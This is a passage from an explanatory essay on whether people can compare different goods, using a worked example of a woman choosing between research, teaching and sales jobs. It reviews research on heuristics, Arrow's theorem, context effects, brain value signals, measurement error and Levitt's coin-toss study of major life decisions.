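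- *Several apply and more than one matters.* These choices are common and hard, and Walasek and Brown think most existing theories cannot explain them.

Nadia's choice is of the last type. Walasek and Brown might say that she treats it as the third type when she favours work on Monday and family on Thursday, because she has a different covering value in mind each day. That would make her consistent, but only because she would be answering a different question each day. She thinks she is asking the same question both times, about which life would be better.

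Their example also seems to allow more comparison than they admit. Suppose the second candidate had an h-index of 61 and a teaching score of 9. Selectors who cared about both research and teaching would surely appoint her, although she is still slightly worse at research. Walasek and Brown could say that the selectors treat such a small difference as a tie. But the selectors would probably not ignore the same difference if her teaching score were only 4.1. If the research gap they will overlook depends on how much better she is at teaching, they are trading research against teaching, at least roughly.

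### Choosing by simple rules

If people can't trade goods against each other, they need another way to choose, such as the simple rules psychologists call "heuristics". Walasek and Brown think that when covering values conflict, people either decide by one value alone or count how many values each option wins on. A variant is to count how many standards each option meets. Nadia could decide by the value of family and friends, and take the teaching post. If she counted wins, she would take the research post, which is better for work and income and worse only for family and friends.

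Both rules are easy to use, and research on heuristics has found many cases in which people choose well while ignoring some information. But the rules can also lead to very bad choices. If the research post meant never seeing her father or friends again, its score for family and friends would fall from 30 to 0, but it would still win by two goods to one. If we include the amounts, its total would be 55.5 on the work-first weights and 46.5 on the family-first weights, well below the teaching post's 64 and 68.

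Someone who decides by one good also has to choose which good to consider first. When people estimate a fact, they can start with whatever clue best predicts it. Walasek and Brown point out that goods can't be ordered this way if there is no higher value to predict, so the order must come from somewhere else. A utilitarian can answer that people could start with whatever good best predicts well-being, but to find that out, somebody has to compare well-being across different lives.

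Counting wins ignores how large the differences are, and this connects Nadia's problem to a theorem about voting. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules for combining several people's rankings into one complete and transitive ranking. He proved that with three or more options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever the individual rankings are.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, the combined ranking does too.
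- How it ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

Walasek and Brown apply the theorem to a single person by treating each good as a voter. Suppose Nadia gets a third offer, a job selling laboratory equipment at an office an hour from her father.

| | Work | Family and friends | Income | Total, work-first weights | Total, family-first weights |
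|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 90 | 30 | 70 | 66 | 60 |
| Teaching | 50 | 90 | 50 | 64 | 68 |
| Sales | 30 | 60 | 90 | 49.5 | 52.5 |

Research beats teaching on work and income, teaching beats sales on work and family, and sales beats research on family and income. If Nadia chose between each pair of jobs by counting wins, her preferences would form a cycle, as the three judges' votes on her jobs did.

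Ranks can also make a choice depend on an option that nobody takes. In one of Walasek and Brown's examples, someone ranks three flats on seven features, adds up the ranks and picks the flat with the lowest total. The first flat gets 13, the second 14 and the third 15. If the second flat is removed, the third gets 10 and the first 11, because the third is better on four of the seven features. Walasek and Brown conclude that people who have only ranks to go on are bound to be inconsistent in some choices.

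This is right about ranks, but people who have no exact rate of exchange between goods may still have more than ranks to go on. Nadia hasn't settled how to weigh work against family, but the sales job scores at least 7.5 points below both other posts on either set of weights, so she can rule it out and escape the circle. Walasek and Brown accept that information about amounts could avoid Arrow's result, so their argument depends on showing that people can't compare amounts of different goods even roughly, which the theorem doesn't show.

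Nadia could also avoid the problem by always choosing what is best for her family. In an election, the equivalent rule would make one voter a dictator, which is unfair to the others. Ignoring her research wouldn't be unfair to it, but Nadia would be neglecting something she cares about.

### Prices and preferences that shift

If people had a general scale of value, they should be able to put fairly steady prices on things that matter to them. Walasek and Brown cite evidence that people can't do this for pain. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Ivo Vlaev and Nick Chater and the neuroscientists Ben Seymour and Raymond Dolan gave volunteers an electric shock and some money, which they could keep or spend on avoiding pain. Walasek and Brown report that what people pay for relief depends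 strongly on how much money they have available.

Richer people can sensibly pay more for almost anything, because each pound matters less to them. But the cash an experimenter hands out barely changes how rich someone is over a lifetime. If that cash changes how much they will pay to avoid a shock, they probably don't have a fixed price in mind.

Other researchers have found money a useful measure of pain. Lancaster University's *How much does it hurt?* describes an experiment in which more than 300 people aged 18 to 60 received mildly painful stimuli. Some rated the pain on a number scale, while others said how much money they would want for going through it again. The amounts of money were a more reliable measure than the ratings. Both results could be correct, since answers in money might be more reliable than ratings and still rise and fall with the cash in people's pockets. Nadia should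 therefore be careful about relying on the exact salary she says she would give up to live near her father.

People's preferences can also seem to depend on how researchers ask about them. In a "choice" task, people see two options and pick one. In a "matching" task, they see the options with one number missing and fill in the number that would make them equally good. For example, Nadia might say what the research post would have to pay to be as good as teaching. If she named less than it pays, we could infer that she prefers research. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), a review, reports an experiment by Amos Tversky and colleagues comparing the two tasks, using options that differed in two respects. Of the 104 people who chose directly, 48 per cent picked the first option, but only 12 per cent of the 170 in the matching task gave answers that favoured it.

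Adding an option can change people's choices too. Psychologists have studied three such effects at length. In the "attraction effect", adding an inferior version of an option makes the original more appealing. If a school in the next town offered Nadia a post just like B but with lower pay, she would have no reason to take it, but she might now prefer B to A. In the "compromise effect", an option becomes more popular when it falls between two extremes, as the hospital laboratory does between research and teaching. In the "similarity effect", a new option takes more support from the option it resembles than from the others.

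Walasek and Brown think that people in these experiments often don't know which covering value they are supposed to use, and that the options on display suggest one. They predict that the effects would disappear if experimenters told people choosing a phone to care mainly about battery life. They may well be right, but this would not show that people lack a common scale, because someone with such a scale could also follow that instruction. Walasek and Brown themselves describe a theory that produces all three effects even though it ranks the options by utility for each of a person's goals. It then treats those rankings as votes.

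These effects are evidence against Nadia having one fixed set of weights. They fit more easily with her having several admissible sets, because an irrelevant offer could then bring one set to mind without making her choose anything she considers worse.

### Value signals in the brain

The main evidence for a common currency comes from brain scans. Activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in the striatum, an area deep in the brain, rises with the value people place on rewards as different as money, tastes, smells, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. In a 2010 experiment by Smith and colleagues, people traded money for the chance to see attractive faces, and activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked the rate at which they exchanged one for the other. We would expect this if the brain converted different goods into one kind of value before choosing.

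Walasek and Brown reply that the same brain activity could appear without any conversion. They cite work by Steven Piantadosi and Benjamin Hayden on the rule of choosing the option that does best on whichever attribute varies most among the options. Someone who followed this rule would often choose as if they were adding up value, so a theory of utility could fit their choices and brain activity and still be false of them. A signal might also show only how well an option meets the person's current goal.

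The neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa found a weakness in this reply. To decide whether two jobs vary more in pay or in friendship, a person must already be able to compare differences in pay with differences in friendship. The rule therefore fails for the goods that are hardest to compare, and Padoa-Schioppa notes that people choose between such goods all the time. Walasek and Brown think his point is a problem for economists who look for utility in the brain, but it is equally a problem for the rule Walasek and Brown use against those economists.

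The scans suggest that people can compare some very different rewards with one another. But those rewards were faces and small sums of money, which are very different from careers. Even with a perfect signal of how much Nadia wanted each post, a utilitarian would not know how good each post would be for her, or how to compare her signal with her father's.

### How much is measurement error

People make slips, misread questions and change their minds for no reason, so some inconsistency would appear even if everyone had stable preferences. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) examine how much of this inconsistency such errors could explain in choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. Since the 1970s, researchers have found that people look more cautious when they choose between gambles than when they state what each is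 worth to them. Many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences and make them up as they go along.

O'Donoghue and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £13 to everyone and an experimenter offers £14 for it, so everyone should prefer the cash. If people make many errors when they choose, perhaps only 60 per cent will take it. If they are more careful when they state a value, 90 per cent may say the ticket is worth less than £14. The percentages differ although everyone has the same stable preference. As long as errors are equally likely in both directions, stable preferences require only that both figures fall on the same side of 50 per cent. If people also differ in their preferences, more combinations are possible.

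The researchers applied tests of this kind to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 more from two recent papers. In 70 to 80 per cent of them, people looked more cautious when choosing, as the usual view predicts. But 80 to 90 per cent of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences. The choice and matching results that Tversky and colleagues reported would also pass the simplest version of the test, since 48 and 12 per cent are both below half. People may have preferred the second option all along and made more errors when choosing directly.

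Random error is unlikely to explain all the inconsistency. The newer experiments recorded choices and valuations by the same people, which allowed a more powerful test. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided these data into 84 groups. Using stronger assumptions about how preferences and errors vary, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of the groups. People were more cautious in their choices in about half the groups and in their valuations in the other half, so the inconsistencies had no general direction. Faulty assumptions could have produced these rejections, as the researchers note, and all the data concern gambles for money.

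Differences between people can also look like inconsistency. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment in which 84 per cent of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58 per cent favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and only 61 per cent favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. If everyone had the same tastes, KitKat should have beaten fruit snacks by even more than it beat M&M's. One explanation is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But people with consistent preferences would produce the same figures if 58 per cent of them ranked KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3 per cent ranked KitKat first and M&M's last, and 39 per cent ranked fruit snacks first (23 per cent preferring KitKat to M&M's and 16 per cent the reverse). Si finds that such differences are enough to explain the pattern in this experiment and in another on judging images.

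Whether Nadia should average her two sets of weights depends on whether her changes of mind are errors. If she has one true set, and her answers on Monday and Thursday miss it by equal amounts in opposite directions, she should average them, as Sidgwick suggested for comparisons of pleasure. The average weights are 0.45 for work, 0.4 for family and friends and 0.15 for income, so teaching wins by 66 points to 63. But if both sets are reasonable and neither is a mistake, the average is just one more reasonable set, and she has no special reason to follow it.

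### Experiments that allow indecision

Most experiments require people to pick something, so they cannot show whether anyone was unable to rank the options. Walasek and Brown describe exceptions, in which Stéphane Deparis and colleagues asked people to choose between flats that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. In some conditions, people could say that they were indifferent or that they could not compare the flats. They said they could not compare them almost 20 per cent of the time, mostly when they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. Some people who call two options equal may therefore mean that they can't rank them. But a utilitarian can't conclude that the flats were incomparable, because people may also say they "cannot compare" things when they merely find it difficult.

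Researchers can learn more by tying payment to people's answers. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people may select several items from each menu. At the end, the experimenters draw one menu at random and ask people to choose again from it. People receive the item they choose, plus the full cash payment if they had selected that item earlier or a smaller one if they hadn't. The design is meant to make people select all the items they like best and no others.

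Nadia could take the small-improvement test by selecting one or more options from each of three menus. Selecting both A and B from the first, both A+ and B from the second, and only A+ from a menu of A and A+ would suggest that she doesn't rank posts A and B. If she were indifferent between them, she would select only A+ from the second menu. The pattern would not prove that the posts are unranked, because someone who thought one was better but didn't know which might also select both.

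*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tests completeness and transitivity without letting people express indecision. It analyses an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices about how to divide a budget between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. People knew that the second account had a one-in-three chance of paying out, but not how the remaining two-thirds was split between the first and the third. Prices changed from round to round.

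Suppose someone buys one combination when a second would have cost less, and later buys the second when the first would have cost less. No complete ranking can explain both purchases if the person always prefers more money to less. Dembo and colleagues treat such a contradiction between two choices as a failure of completeness, and one that appears only across three or more choices as a failure of transitivity.

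Only 20 of the 154 people made no contradictory choices. The median person contradicted themselves in four pairs of choices, but these contradictions were small, and cutting the person's budgets by only 3.6 per cent would remove them all. Everyone who was inconsistent had at least one contradiction between two choices, and only 25 people had any longer cycles of contradictory choices that did not contain such a pair. The results were very similar in a matching experiment with 168 people who knew all the odds.

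These results suggest that completeness fails more often than transitivity, although a careless mistake would also produce a contradiction between two choices. The participants were also choosing under uncertainty with only money at stake, whereas Nadia has to weigh different goods. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people can rank careers.

The results do raise a doubt about the standard gamble, which assumes that people maximise expected utility. Nobody in the experiment did so perfectly, and only 28.6 per cent of participants came within 10 per cent of doing so by the same budget measure. More than three-quarters came that close to having some consistent ranking. If Nadia is like the participants, her ranking of possible lives may be more reliable than the exact figures of 66 and 64 that she got by imagining gambles.

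### Settling major decisions with a coin

Laboratory choices are a poor guide to how people decide whether to leave a job or a marriage. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Levitt (2020) studied such decisions with a website where people struggling with one could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant keeping things as they were. Over about a year, the site recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. Levitt surveyed users two and six months later, and also surveyed some of their friends or relatives.

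After two months, 63 per cent of those who replied had followed the coin, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it had made no difference. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or having a child, the figure was 56 per cent. People who got heads on an important decision were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than people who got tails.

People who made a change were happier than people who didn't, but this alone proves little, since the two groups may have differed in other ways. The coin gave Levitt a fairer comparison, because chance decided who got heads. His figures for important decisions imply that after six months, people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale than people who got tails. If the coin affected happiness only by leading some people to act differently, all of that gap must come from the 11.2 per cent whose decisions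 it changed. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives them an average gain of about 2.15 points. The standard error of this estimate is 0.65, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. After two months the estimated gain was 0.55 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and Levitt found no clear gain from less important changes at either time.

If these people's options had been exactly equal in happiness, it should have made no difference on average which one they took. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. His result supports the ignorance diagnosis for at least some hard choices, since many people who could not decide seem to have had a better option, as measured by happiness.

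Some of these choices were not evenly balanced. Before tossing the coin, people estimated how likely they were to make the change, and it influenced even some who had said 20 or 90 per cent. The gain might also come partly from commitment, since people who stay in a job may keep wondering whether to leave. If so, staying wholeheartedly might have been just as good.

The people in the study were unusual too. Most had heard of it through media connected with *Freakonomics*, the popular economics book Levitt co-wrote, and they tended to be young, male and well educated. They were also willing to let a coin influence their lives. Only 8,159 completed the six-month survey, and those who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to reply. Levitt used the reports from friends and relatives to check for bias. He found no sign that it had greatly distorted the estimated gain in happiness, but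 there were too few reports to rule that out.

A utilitarian would also want to know how these choices affected other people. The surveys measured the happiness of people who ended relationships but not of the partners they left. Someone who counts achievement or love as part of well-being could add that a person may be happier after quitting a job but have given up something more valuable.

Levitt left out choices between two new options, such as which college to attend or which house to buy, because there was no common way to classify one option as the change. Nadia's choice between two job offers is one of these, so his result doesn't help her decide between research and teaching. If she could also have stayed in a job she was already thinking of leaving, his result would have given her some reason to leave.
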